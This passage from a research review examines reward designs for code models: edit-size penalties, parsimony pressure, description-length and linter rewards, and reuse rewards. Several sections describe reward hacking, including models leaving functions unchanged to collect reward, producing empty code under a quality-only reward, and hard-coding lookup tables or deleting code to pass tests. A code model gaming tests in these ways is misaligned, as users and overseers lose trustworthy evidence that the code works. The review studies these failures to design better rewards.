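| Rejection-sampled fine-tuning | 0.782 | 0.780 | 0.107 | 0.501 | 25.7% |
| DPO | 0.752 | 0.787 | 0.092 | 0.348 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.802 | 0.782 | 0.050 | 0.185 | 33.2% |

Supervised fine-tuning did best on familiar bugs and worst on new ones. The model had apparently memorised how to undo particular kinds of damage, and its LiveCodeBench score fell by nearly half. Its tiny edits on new bugs are weak evidence that it learned to edit minimally, because edit size was measured only on repairs that passed. The other three methods repaired about the same share of new bugs, but reinforcement learning made the least unnecessary change and was the only method that did not lower the LiveCodeBench score.

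This table has no row for the untrained model on the same bugs, so it can't show whether training changed the success rate. A second comparison does, using exactly one bug per program in both training and testing:

| Training | Pass@1 | Excess edit distance | Added cognitive complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.745 | 0.089 | 0.425 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.390 | −0.001 | 0.003 |
| Rejection-sampled fine-tuning | 0.758 | 0.061 | 0.263 |
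| DPO | 0.640 | 0.013 | 0.005 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.753 | 0.024 | 0.113 |

Reinforcement learning cut the excess editing by 73% and left Pass@1 essentially unchanged. DPO made even smaller edits, but its repair rate was about 10 percentage points lower than the untrained model's. DPO had matched reinforcement learning in the first comparison, so its success depends on the setup.

Reinforcement learning used 16 attempts per program, twice as many as the two methods that learned from the model's own repairs. When Zhu and colleagues reduced this to eight, Pass@1 fell from 0.782 to 0.763 and the excess fell from 0.050 to 0.030. With four attempts, Pass@1 was 0.755 and the excess was 0.046. The larger number of attempts therefore doesn't explain the smaller edits. The excess changed by up to 0.02 without consistently rising or falling as attempts were reduced, so differences of that size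 between methods may be chance.

### Which part of the reward matters

Zhu and colleagues then changed the reward and kept the rest of the training the same. These are the results on new types of bug:

| Reward | Pass@1 | Excess edit distance | Added cognitive complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.735 | 0.189 | 0.677 |
| Edit size only | 0.775 | 0.070 | 0.284 |
| Edit size and cognitive complexity | 0.770 | 0.151 | 0.769 |
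| Correctness and edit size | 0.782 | 0.050 | 0.185 |

Adding the edit penalty to the correctness reward made the edits smaller and raised Pass@1 by 4.7 points. In the prompting tests, asking for smaller edits had the same two benefits.

The run on edit size alone is harder to explain, because a model that returned the faulty function unchanged would score slightly higher than one that repaired it, yet the model still repaired 77.5% of the functions. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to their tasks, in which the correct solution is always a tiny edit. Alternatively, failed repairs may have kept their fixed score of −0.2 in this run, in which case the reward still depended on correctness.

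Rewarding low cognitive complexity as well as correctness produced more complex repairs than rewarding correctness alone. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the complexity score is too coarse for local repairs. Changing an operator or index usually adds no branch, so many good and bad edits get the same score.

They also tried LoRA, a form of training that uses fewer computing resources. It keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small set of additional ones. The rank determines how many weights are added.

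| Rank | Pass@1 | Excess edit distance | Change on LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.738 | 0.166 | −2.2 points |
| 16 | 0.805 | 0.087 | −0.5 points |
| 64 | 0.797 | 0.051 | +0.1 points |
| All weights trained | 0.782 | 0.050 | +0.6 points |

At rank 64, LoRA matched full training almost exactly. The results only partly support Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that minimal editing is a stylistic preference and not a new skill. Repair success stopped improving at rank 16, but edits kept shrinking up to rank 64, so minimal editing needed more capacity than the repairs did. Someone could switch LoRA's extra weights on for repairs and off for other work. Training the 4B model takes about three hours on eight A100 processors.

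The habit carried over to real bugs in another language, Java. Zhu and colleagues used bugs from the Defects4J collection that developers had fixed within a single method.

| Model | Bugs repaired | Tokens changed per repair | Excess edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.4% → 7.0% | 51.9 → 35.3 | 0.114 → 0.060 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14.9% → 14.5% | 40.3 → 34.5 | 0.105 → 0.074 |

These models were trained only on artificial Python bugs, so the smaller edits aren't just a memorised response to those bugs. But the models fixed few bugs, and the average edit sizes before and after training may cover different bugs. The drop in edit size was also smaller for the larger model.

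### Learning from pairs and examples

Some earlier systems aim for small repairs without using an edit penalty in reinforcement learning. AdaPatcher (Dai and colleagues, 2025) first looks for the bug in a record of the program's execution. It then learns to prefer smaller changes through DPOP, a variant of DPO that discourages the model from lowering the probability of the preferred answer.

Zhu and colleagues had no execution records, so they tested only AdaPatcher's second stage, on their own data. With all weights trained, DPOP reached a Pass@1 of 0.718 and an excess of 0.064, compared with 0.782 and 0.050 for reinforcement learning. With LoRA, DPOP reached 0.783 and 0.082, compared with 0.797 and 0.051 for reinforcement learning. These results favour reinforcement learning over DPOP, but they aren't a fair test of AdaPatcher as a whole, because its search for the bug may well be what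 keeps its edits small. In the prompting tests, an instruction to find the bug first also helped keep edits small.

PAFT (Yang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes models to preserve existing code, so it belongs with the supervised methods. Plain supervised fine-tuning collapsed on new types of bug, which is a reason to test any supervised method on bugs unlike those in its training data.

### Scaling the penalty by the developer's edit

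In the experiments so far, every training bug had a tiny fix. Real changes vary in size, and a fixed penalty on edit size would treat a necessary 40-line change as worse than a 2-line one. *CROCODIL* (Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures each edit against the one the developer made.

In one experiment, five models wrote their own versions of functions from Rust projects and then made the changes from real pull requests to their own and each other's versions. The four open-weight models changed their own code less than other models' code in 14 of 16 pairings, though the difference was statistically significant in only seven. Claude Haiku 4.5 did not show this pattern.

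For an edit that changes $c$ characters and $l$ lines, the size is $D = (c+1)(l+1)$. With $D_m$ for the model's edit and $D_h$ for the developer's, the similarity reward is

$$R_{\text{sim}} = \frac{1}{1 + 0.33 \, D_m / D_h}$$

The execution reward gives 0.2 if the code compiles, up to 0.4 for tests that the old code already passed, and up to 0.4 for tests of the new behaviour. The total reward is the product of the two.

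Suppose the developer changed 30 characters on 2 lines, so $D_h = 31 \times 3 = 93$.

| Model's edit | $R_{\text{sim}}$ | Execution reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 characters on 2 lines, passes everything | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 60 characters on 4 lines, passes everything | 0.48 | 1 | 0.48 |
| No change, code compiles, fails all the new tests | 0.996 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| No change, code doesn't compile | 0.996 | 0 | 0 |

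A correct edit twice the size of the developer's can therefore earn less than leaving the function unchanged. Making no edit is risky, because other changes in the pull request may stop the old version from compiling. But a model that usually fails the task may still earn more on average by not editing.

Zhong and colleagues trained Olmo3 7B, the model that made the largest edits, on 355 tasks. After training, it returned the function unchanged in about 20% of cases. They consider this reasonable caution when the model doesn't know how to make a change, but the reward would also encourage the model to leave the function unchanged when it could have tried.

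The first two columns of figures give the average number of characters changed, before and after training. The second of these covers only tasks that the model solved both times.

| Code written by | All tasks | Tasks solved both times | Tasks with all tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | 413 → 233 | 93 → 74 | 16.9% → 19.1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 414 → 201 | 157 → 106 | 16.2% → 18.4% |
| Olmo3.1 32B | 376 → 221 | 94 → 96 | 20.0% → 25.3% |
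| Olmo3 7B itself | 291 → 166 | 106 → 58 | 24.1% → 20.3% |

Edits shrank by 41% to 51% across all tasks. On tasks solved both times, they shrank by 20% in the first row, 33% in the second and not at all in the third (the last row covers at most ten tasks). Much of the overall reduction must therefore come from shorter failed edits, including those that changed nothing.

The model still solved more tasks with other models' code, and with Claude Haiku 4.5's code the share of tasks it solved rose from 12.4% to 20.9%. A prompt with strict rules against unnecessary changes raised the share to 19.3% on the same code but had mixed effects elsewhere. Zhong and colleagues didn't train a model on the execution reward alone, so it's unclear whether the similarity reward increased or reduced the gains.

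Training improved the edit in one of the paper's examples and made it worse in another. In the first, the model had to add a case for a new processor type. Before training, it also invented a definition that stopped the program from compiling, and after training it added only the case. In the second, a function's error type had been renamed. The untrained model updated the return type correctly, but the trained model kept the old one.

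### Patches for whole repositories

*BOOSTAPR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies an edit penalty to repository tasks. Its model, based on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, receives a bug report and code from the repository and writes a patch in one go, without searching the repository or running commands.

They sampled four patches per task, ran the tests, and gave each patch a score that combines whether it applies cleanly, what share of the tests it passes, and a penalty for size:

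$$r_{\text{diff}} = -\min(\eta \, |\Delta|, \; r_{\max})$$

Here $|\Delta|$ is the size of the patch and $\eta$ is the penalty per unit. The penalty stops growing at $r_{\max}$. If it reached that limit at 100 lines, a patch of 1,000 lines would be penalised no more than a patch of 100 lines. The cap limits the penalty on large fixes that are necessary, but it also removes any incentive to shorten a very long patch slightly.

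A second model learned to predict these scores, and its predictions served as the reward in reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues gave this model the patch without the bug report to keep it from favouring patches for easy bugs. Without the report, however, it also can't account for how large a fix the bug needs.

A third model divided the reward among the lines of the patch. To train it, Li and colleagues labelled every changed passage as helpful if the patch passed its tests, so a needless check in a working patch counted as a good example. The block-removal tests by Goel and colleagues suggest correcting this by labelling a passage as helpful only if removing it makes a test fail.

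The finished model resolved 40.7% of SWE-bench Verified, 22.9 points more than the original. That gain comes from the whole procedure, which also included fine-tuning on working patches by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it is little evidence of the edit penalty's effect. It does show that a model trained with a mild penalty can still improve greatly on repository tasks. The success rate doesn't measure whether the penalty made patches shorter.

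### Rewards for resembling the developer patch

SWE-RL and Nemotron-Cascade reward patches for resembling the developer's patch. This requires no test runs, so it is easier to train on large numbers of past bug fixes. Li and colleagues report that a 70-billion-parameter model trained with SWE-RL resolved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified.

A reward of this kind affects size indirectly. SWE-RL compares the texts with a function from Python's standard library, which finds matching passages and calculates

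$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2 \times \text{matching characters}}{\text{length of both patches together}}$$

For a developer patch of 100 characters, this gives:

| Model's patch | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Identical to the developer patch | 200 / 200 = 1 |
| The developer patch plus 100 characters of needless checks | 200 / 300 = 0.67 |
| Only half of the developer patch | 100 / 150 = 0.67 |
| A different, correct fix of 60 characters, 20 of them matching | 40 / 160 = 0.25 |

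Needless code and missing code both lower the score, by the same amount in this example. The reward therefore favours patches close to the developer's length, not the shortest possible ones. This gives some protection against half-finished fixes, but it also penalises shorter correct solutions and rewards copying any unnecessary code in the developer's patch. A patch that fails because of one wrong character would still score nearly 1. Combining an edit penalty with tests avoids these three problems, though it depends on how thorough the tests are.

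### What the penalty does to success

These are the main results side by side, with each trained model compared to its starting point:

| Method | Model | Task | Edit size | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EA-GRPO | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Python functions | minimal repairs: 60.7% → 81.6% of attempts | 86.3% → 91.2% |
| EA-GRPO | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Python functions | minimal repairs: 33.7% → 68.0% of attempts | 53.8% → 79.1% |
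| Reward by Zhu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | functions with one planted bug | excess: 0.089 → 0.024 | 74.5% → 75.3% |
| Reward by Zhu and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | Java methods with real bugs | excess: 0.105 → 0.074 | 14.9% → 14.5% |
| CROCODIL | Olmo3 7B | changes to Rust functions by Qwen3.5 | characters changed: 413 → 233 | 16.9% → 19.1% |
| BoostAPR | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | repository patches written in one go | – | 17.8% → 40.7% |

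The last column overstates the penalties' effect on success, because these models also learned from test results. Compared with the same training without the penalty, Ke and colleagues found changes in Pass@1 of +1.4, −1.5, +0.3 and +4.7 points, and Zhu and colleagues found +4.7. So when a model gets one attempt at repairing a small function, an edit penalty usually doesn't lower the success rate and sometimes raises it.

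But in both studies the correct repair was always small, so a model rarely had to choose between a short edit and a complete one. CROCODIL trained a model on real developers' changes, and the model started to leave out requested changes.

### Agents that work in several steps

No published experiment seems to have trained a multi-step repository agent with a penalty on edit size and compared it with the same agent trained without one. BoostAPR comes closest, but its model writes a patch without exploring the repository or testing the patch.

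Ke and colleagues expect their method to carry over to whole projects, but there is second-hand evidence against this. Vaughan (2026), a blogger summarising the study of RECAP by Luo and colleagues, lists figures of 49 to 102 for PRepair (the system that uses EA-GRPO) and 50 to 89 for AdaPatcher at repository scale. These appear to be the numbers of resolved tasks lost out of 500, since the same list gives a gain of up to 42 for RECAP, which matches RECAP's result for SWE-agent. However, both systems were trained on single functions, so even large losses wouldn't show how an agent would perform if it were trained with an edit penalty in repositories from the start.

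The existing formulas would also need changes. EA-GRPO applies its penalty only when at least seven of eight attempts pass. If an agent solves a task half the time, about 3.5% of groups meet that threshold, compared with about 81% if it solves the task 90% of the time. The agent would therefore learn to keep its patches small almost entirely from easy tasks. Ke and colleagues' results suggest that the threshold could simply be removed, since doing so made little difference when the coefficient was small.

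Excess edit distance is divided by the length of the code, so the same needless edit counts for less in a larger codebase. Adding 60 needless tokens gives an excess of 0.37 in a function of 100 tokens, but only about 0.00006 in a repository of a million. The reward would have to use the length of the patch instead, perhaps relative to the developer's patch, as in CROCODIL.

The reward also has to specify which changes count. Most of the extra edits that Goel and colleagues found on SWE-bench Verified were new tests written by the agents, and those tests caught many bugs. A penalty on every added line would discourage agents from writing them. A better penalty would apply only to non-test code in the final patch. The agent could then still add print statements or try out a fix while it works, as long as it cleans up afterwards.

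## Rewards for simpler programs and for reuse

An edit penalty is based on how much a repair changes the existing code. When an agent writes a new function or file, there is no earlier version, so all of the new code counts as the edit and the penalty simply penalizes length. The shortest code that passes the tests can be a bad program. For example, the shortest of the three leap-year functions in the section on special-casing returns `year == 2024`.

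Rewards for new code therefore need another measure of simplicity. Researchers have tried the length of the whole program, the number of bits needed to encode it, the findings of code-analysis tools and the judgement of a second model. A reward for calling existing functions would address duplication directly, but no one seems to have tested one.

### Charging for length

Unnecessary code was a problem in genetic programming before language models existed. Genetic programming starts with a population of random programs and gives each a fitness score, for example the number of test cases it gets right. The next generation contains more copies of the fitter programs, with random changes and with parts swapped between them. In the early 1990s, researchers noticed that the average program often began to grow rapidly after a number of generations without getting fitter. This growth is called bloat,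 and *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (2018) quotes a definition of it: "program growth without (significant) return in terms of fitness".

One explanation is that long programs far outnumber short ones of the same fitness, so a search that ignores length drifts towards long programs. Another is that useless code protects a program, because a random change to that code doesn't affect what the program does. The second explanation doesn't apply to language models, because their training doesn't change programs at random.

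The simplest remedy is parsimony pressure, which subtracts a charge for length from the fitness:

$$f'(x) = f(x) - c \, \ell(x)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the fitness of program $x$, $\ell(x)$ is its length and $c$ is the charge per unit of length. Suppose a population has four programs, and each one's share of the next generation is proportional to its score:

| Length | Fitness | Score with $c = 0.12$ | Score with $c = 0.2$ |
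|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 2.8 | 2 |
| 20 | 6 | 3.6 | 2 |
| 30 | 6 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 40 | 8 | 3.2 | 0 |

The programs have an average length of 25. Without a length penalty, selection raises the expected average to 27.5, because longer programs tend to be fitter. A penalty of 0.12 keeps the average at 25. A penalty of 0.2 lowers it to 15 but eliminates the fittest program. Too high a penalty can leave a population of tiny programs that do nothing useful. The reward that Zhu and colleagues used for repairs carries a similar risk, since a passing repair with a large excess scores below a failed one.

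The charge that keeps the average length constant is

$$c = \frac{\text{Cov}(\ell, f)}{\text{Var}(\ell)}$$

The covariance in the numerator is positive when longer programs tend to be fitter, and the variance in the denominator measures how much the lengths differ. In the example, $c$ is 15/125, or 0.12. The right value of $c$ changes as the population changes, so a fixed value controls size only partly. Later researchers worked out how to reset $c$ in every generation.

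Penalizing program size, known as parsimony pressure, often lowered the average fitness that genetic programming reached. Soule and Foster (1998) found that the low averages came from some populations that failed completely, while others did well under the same penalty. This is a good reason to repeat a training run several times before deciding whether a simplicity reward works. In experiments on four problems, Luke and Panait (2006) found that combining a size penalty with a hard limit on nesting depth generally worked better than using either alone.

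A gentler method, lexicographic parsimony pressure, prefers the shorter program only when two are equally fit. The edit-aware reward by Ke and colleagues comes close to this when its coefficient is small, because every correct repair then scores well above every wrong one. *Destructiveness of Lexicographic Parsimony Pressure and Alleviation by a Concatenation Crossover* (2018) describes an artificial problem on which lexicographic parsimony pressure can hinder the search, because it suppresses the random drift through equally fit programs that would otherwise lead to a better one. An agent that builds a program in stages could face a similar problem if training penalized length at every stage, because a general design often needs extra code before it becomes useful.

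### Bits instead of lines

Some researchers in genetic programming used a fitness function that added the bits needed to encode a program to the bits needed to encode its errors. Because both were measured in bits, it was clear how much program size should count relative to errors.

Kovačič, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design*, use bits to judge how well a shared library replaces repeated code in a collection of Python programs. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the library and $\rho'_n$ the rewritten version of program $\rho_n$. The goal is to minimise

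$$\begin{cases} -\log p(\mathcal{L}) + \sum_n -\log p(\rho'_n \mid \mathcal{L}) & \text{if every program passes at least as many tests as before} \\ \infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that a language model assigns to a text, and $p(\rho'_n \mid \mathcal{L})$ is the probability it assigns to a program after reading the library. With base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits. A token that the model gives a probability of 1/2 adds one bit to the description length, and a token with a probability of 1/8 adds three.

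Kovačič and colleagues prefer this measure to counting tokens because the shortest program is often unreadable. A cryptic program of 12 tokens at three bits each comes to 36 bits, while an ordinary one of 20 tokens at one bit each comes to 20. The measure therefore favours code that is both short and conventional.

A shared function adds bits to the library but saves bits in every program that calls it. Suppose three programs each contain their own 200-bit date parser and 300 bits of other code. A slightly more general parser in a library takes 220 bits, and each call to it takes 15.

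| Arrangement | Library | Three programs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each program has its own parser | 0 | 3 × 500 = 1,500 | 1,500 |
| One shared parser | 220 | 3 × 315 = 945 | 1,165 |

The shared parser saves 335 bits. With only one program, moving the parser into a library would increase the total from 500 bits to 535. In general, a shared function reduces the total if the number of programs times the saving in each (here 185 bits) exceeds the number of bits the function takes in the library.

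However, language models are very good at predicting repeated text, so copies add few bits. Suppose an agent moves all three programs, including their date parsers, into the library and leaves three short calls behind. If the second and third parsers take only 20 bits each because the first is already in the model's context, the library takes 1,140 bits and the total is 1,185. That is almost as good as sharing one parser, although all three copies still exist. Common defensive checks may also add few bits, because a model that often writes them assigns them a high probability.

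### Choosing a library

The idea comes from library learning, in which systems such as DreamCoder and Stitch extracted shared subroutines from many small programs. Kovačič and colleagues note that such work has mostly covered small, restricted domains. Their own method, Librarian, works on ordinary Python:

1. A language model summarises what each program does, and the method groups programs with similar summaries.
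2. For each group of three programs, a model picks out functions already in the library that could help.
3. OpenAI's o4-mini writes eight candidate versions of the three programs, along with any new library functions.
4. The method discards candidates that pass fewer tests than the originals and keeps the one with the smallest description length, as measured by Qwen2.5-7B. If no candidate qualifies, the originals stay.

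Librarian selects among samples from an existing model without training it. Kovačič and colleagues suggest that the measure it uses for selection could also be a reward in reinforcement learning.

The tests used solutions to programming-contest problems, in collections of 30 programs. The results are averages over ten collections for Librarian and eight for the agents. Description length and token counts are relative to the original programs.

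| | Tests passed | Description length | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Librarian | 90.7% | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 3.7) | 93.9% | 1.07 | 1.40 |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | 84.4% | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| Codex (codex-mini) | 82.0% | 0.87 | 1.02 |

Librarian's pass rate is 6.3 points higher than the original programs', but it couldn't have fallen, because the method rejects any candidate that passes fewer tests. The main text reports a pass rate of 82.5% for Sonnet 3.7, which would put it below Librarian, but the eight separate results average 93.9%. Librarian's advantage in size is clearer than its advantage in correctness.

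In the last row, the Codex agent added about 230 tokens to every collection and left the complexity and pass rate unchanged. It had apparently not refactored the programs at all, yet their description length fell by 13%. This is probably because the formula scores each rewritten program after the library, and almost any Python code at the start makes the rest easier to predict. A reward based on description length should therefore score the original programs after the same text. Librarian's gain can't come only from this effect, because Librarian also cut the number of tokens by a third.

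The average library had about ten functions, each called about five times. But 38% of the functions had only one caller, so they moved code without sharing it.

Kovačič and colleagues also selected candidates by token count and by cyclomatic complexity, to see whether a simpler measure would do. Minimising description length also reduced token count and cyclomatic complexity, but minimising either of those didn't reliably reduce description length. In one example, two sets of rewritten programs both passed their tests. The set with the smaller description length had a library containing a general function for flipping the bits of a number. The other set's library contained `build_max_beauty_perm`, which is most of the solution to a single contest problem.

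Four people then compared pairs of refactorings for 19 problems. Their choices matched description length best, though token count also did reasonably well. This is weak support because the judges, who didn't know the scores, were study authors. The pairs also included the refactorings with the highest and lowest scores on the language model's measure, which may have favored that measure.

A library should also make later programs easier to write. To test this, Kovačič and colleagues used REGAL, an earlier library-learning method, to generate five candidate libraries and kept the one with the smallest description length. With that library, GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 69.9% of simple drawing problems, compared with 49.3% with the original REGAL. On problems about dates, the rate rose from 90.2% to 94.7%. Some of the gain may come from having five candidates to choose from, regardless of the measure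 used to choose.

The agents did much worse on whole repositories. Kovačič and colleagues asked them to merge the shared code of two related projects into one library, and in all ten cases the result had a larger description length than the originals. With Sonnet 4, it grew by 22% to 115%. The agents sometimes wrote a library and imported it, but then rewrote its functions instead of calling them. One agent imported `throttle_upstream` from the library under a different name and then defined a new `throttle_upstream` in the same file. Kovačič and colleagues did not run Librarian on repositories, so it has only been shown to work on short programs. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

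### Scores from code-analysis tools

Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, combined several static-analysis tools into a single reward. The tools report problems such as unused variables or overly complex functions, and each finding has a weight, from 0.5 for a remark to 10 for a critical problem. If $W$ is the sum of the weights, the quality score is

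$$r_{\text{quality}} = \frac{1}{1 + W}$$

The total reward also includes the share of tests passed and a score for putting the answer in a single, well-formed code block:

$$r = 0.2 \, r_{\text{format}} + 0.3 \, r_{\text{correct}} + 0.5 \, r_{\text{quality}}$$

A low-severity finding has a weight of 1 and a medium one 2.5. By these formulas, a faulty program can beat a correct one:

| Program | Tests passed | $W$ | Quality | Reward |
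|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no findings | all | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Correct, one medium and two low findings | all | 4.5 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Wrong, no findings | none | 0 | 1 | 0.70 |

Robeyns and Aitchison trained three small models on 200 Python problems that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written to bring out quality faults. They compared each with the same model trained without the quality score:

| Model | Quality score | Share of tests passed |
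|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 → 0.878 | 0.567 → 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 → 0.894 | 0.601 → 0.609 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 → 0.864 | 0.305 → 0.217 |

Code quality rose in all three models, but OLMo's correctness fell by more than a quarter, contrary to the paper's conclusion that correctness didn't suffer. OLMo was the smallest and least accurate model, and clean code may have been easier for it to learn than correct code, as one would expect from a reward that gives more weight to quality.

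Training a model on a quality score could teach it to score well on the measuring tools without writing better code. To check this, Robeyns and Aitchison showed people pairs of answers from the two Qwen models, without saying which model wrote which, and asked them to pick the better code. People chose the quality-trained model's answer in 78.6% of 159 comparisons, which is good evidence that they could see the improvement. The result doesn't show how much simplicity influenced their choices, because this model also passed more tests and the raters may have noticed mistakes in the other model's answers.

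The quality-trained model's code was also shorter on average, even though the tools flag missing documentation and type annotations, and adding these makes code longer. In one published example, the task was to add up the entries of a list at certain positions. The model trained without the quality score imported an unused library and guarded against an error that couldn't occur. The quality-trained model's version had neither, but it added an unnecessary check for an empty list, since the rest of the function already returns zero in that case.

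The tools can find code that never runs, but not a check that runs and never affects the result. The tools' listed checks don't look for a second version of an existing function either. This kind of quality score is therefore better suited to detecting untidy code than over-engineering or duplication. Zhu and colleagues added a related signal, cognitive complexity, to their reward, and it made repairs more complex.

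In *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards*, Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with PPO. The reward is a weighted sum of scores for valid syntax, findings from a linter (a tool that checks code for likely mistakes and poor style), test results, and similarity to a reference solution's data flow. It also includes a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

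One method assigns each linter finding to the tokens that caused it, rather than giving the whole program one score. An unused import can therefore lower the reward for the import line only. Test results can't be traced to specific tokens, so the method spreads the reward from tests evenly over the code.

After training, the model solved 65.3% of the problems in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, compared with 46.0% before. This doesn't show how much the linter contributed, because the reward also included tests, and Jolfaei and colleagues leave separating the components to future work. They don't report a change in code quality. They also want to reduce a length bias in the reward, which is a serious concern when the goal is shorter programs.

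*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, describes a similar system called REAL, which rewards secure and maintainable code as well as correctness. When its developers rewarded quality alone, the model produced empty code or comments. The review also cites a project called LPO, in which repeated rounds of security improvements made programs over-engineered. Training on those programs made the model's code less useful.

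### Judgement by another model

A language model can judge things that fixed rules miss, such as whether a check makes sense for the task. Researchers often give the model a rubric, a list of specific criteria, to make its judgements more consistent.

*SWE-TRACE* (2026) uses rubrics to train agents that work in repositories. For each reported issue, a model writes criteria for how the agent should proceed. These can cover which files and functions are relevant, what kind of change to make, whether the agent repeats checks that don't help, and whether it stays within a reasonable number of steps. Each criterion has its own weight. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also uses a rubric-based judging model to train software engineering agents.

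A rubric like this could discourage unnecessary code. For the username bug, it could require the patch to change only the two patterns and leave the handling of missing names alone. It could also name a helper that the agent should call. But the criteria in *SWE-TRACE* mostly concern finding the right place in the code and working efficiently, so a good score on them doesn't mean that a patch is simple. If the model writes a rubric that favors a missing-name check, the reward will encourage the agent to add one.

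The effect on readability and maintenance is also poorly tested. *Beyond Passing Tests* reports that a project called Themis has trained reward models to judge these qualities, but the review found no well-documented study that used such a model as a reward and then measured the result independently. Training against a judge can also change the length of the code, and most measures of readability and complexity change with length, so an apparent improvement may be mostly a change in length. The review found no study of code that controlled for length.

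### A reward for calling existing functions

Masud and colleagues sort the rewards in more than 50 papers into five kinds: test and compiler results, test coverage, similarity to a reference, retrieval, and learned preferences. None of the five rewards reuse. The closest is retrieval, which rewards finding relevant code. For example, RLCoder rewards a model for fetching context that makes the correct completion easier to predict. But the RepoReuse results showed that finding code isn't enough to make agents use it.

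RepoReuse could provide a more direct reward, although Ma and colleagues use it only for measurement. Each task lists reuse targets, so the reward could include the share of them that the agent calls. Repeated calls to the same function count once, and a call doesn't count if the agent has defined its own function with the same name.

Masud and colleagues recommend rewarding secondary qualities only when the code is correct, where possible. Following that advice, a reuse reward for $n$ targets, of which the agent missed $m$, could be

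$$R = \begin{cases} 1 - \beta \, \dfrac{m}{n} & \text{if all tests pass} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The main choice is what counts as a miss. It could be any target that the agent didn't call, or only one that it rewrote. Take the earlier request for a function that imports users from a spreadsheet, which has four targets, and set $\beta$ to 0.2:

| Attempt | Tests | Reward if every uncalled target is a miss | Reward if only rewritten targets are |
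|---|---|---|---|
| Calls all four | pass | 1 | 1 |
| Calls three and checks the postcode with a built-in Python method | pass | 0.95 | 1 |
| Calls two and copies most of `clean_record` | pass | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Calls all four but returns the wrong users | fail | 0 | 0 |

The first version penalises the second attempt, although using a built-in method is a good solution. The second version avoids this, but it would miss copies of small helpers such as `matches_whole`, which RepoReuse's rule for rewritten functions doesn't cover. Since neither version handles every case correctly, a small coefficient seems sensible.

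An agent could also earn the reward by calling a function and ignoring the result. One safeguard would be to replace that function with one that raises an error and rerun the tests. If they still pass, the call probably did nothing useful and shouldn't count.

Producing enough tasks should be feasible, since Ma and colleagues generate theirs automatically. They check that the reference solution passes the tests and calls the target functions, and that an empty solution fails. Ordinary bug reports don't list target functions. The functions called in the developer's patch could serve as targets, but the developer may also have overlooked a helper. A reward based on description length wouldn't need targets, but it would only weakly discourage copying, because repeated text adds little to the description length.

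It is harder to reward an agent for writing functions that are easy to reuse. In RepoReuse, a function written for the first request may not be needed until the third, which a new session of the agent handles. If the function's interface is awkward, a reward for the third session alone would penalise the agent for failing to call the function, but not for writing it badly in the first place. *CODESKILL* (2026) deals with a similar delay by training a model to write skills, which are reusable instructions for a coding model. It measures the coding model's average performance over four attempts at a task without the skill, then rewards the skill by how much it improves on that average. The same approach could reward a new function for helping an agent with later requests.

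## How simplicity rewards go wrong

A simplicity reward favors the smaller or simpler of two programs that pass the tests, even when that program is worse. Some of the resulting failures have already appeared in training runs. Others follow from how the rewards work, but nobody has tested for them yet.

### Short programs that are wrong

Suppose a model has to write a function that turns 1 into "1st", 2 into "2nd" and so on. It could store the answers:

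```python
def ordinal(n):
    known = {1: "1st", 2: "2nd", 3: "3rd"}
    return known[n]
```

Or it could write a general rule:

```python
def ordinal(n):
    if n % 100 in (11, 12, 13):
        return f"{n}th"
    last = n % 10
    endings = {1: "st", 2: "nd", 3: "rd"}
    if last in endings:
        return f"{n}{endings[last]}"
    return f"{n}th"
```

If the tests try only 1, 2 and 3, both versions pass. Any penalty on length then favours the lookup, which raises an error for every other number. With tests for every number from 1 to 50, the lookup needs 50 entries to pass:

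| Program | Lines | Characters | 3 tests | 50 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup with 3 entries | 3 | 76 | pass | fail |
| Lookup with 50 entries | 3 | 628 | pass | pass |
| General rule | 8 | 205 | pass | pass |

The lookup grows with the number of tests but the rule doesn't, so once the lookup has about 15 entries, it has more characters than the rule. A penalty on the number of lines wouldn't capture this difference, because all 50 entries fit on one line.

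Even 50 tests miss some cases. The rule uses `n % 100` because 111 should become "111th". If the model writes `n in (11, 12, 13)` instead, the function is six characters shorter and passes all 50 tests, but it returns "111st" for 111. A penalty on characters favours this version until someone adds a test for 111.

This danger is only argued so far. No published experiment seems to have tested whether a length penalty makes language models hard-code more answers.

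### Deleting code to pass the tests

Deletion has a longer record, from repair systems that predate language models. GenProg, RSRepair and AE tried many small changes to a faulty program and kept those that passed the tests. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) gives their results on 105 bugs and feature changes:

| System | Correct patches | Patches that passed but were wrong |
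|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 2 | 16 |
| RSRepair | 2 | 8 |
| AE | 3 | 24 |

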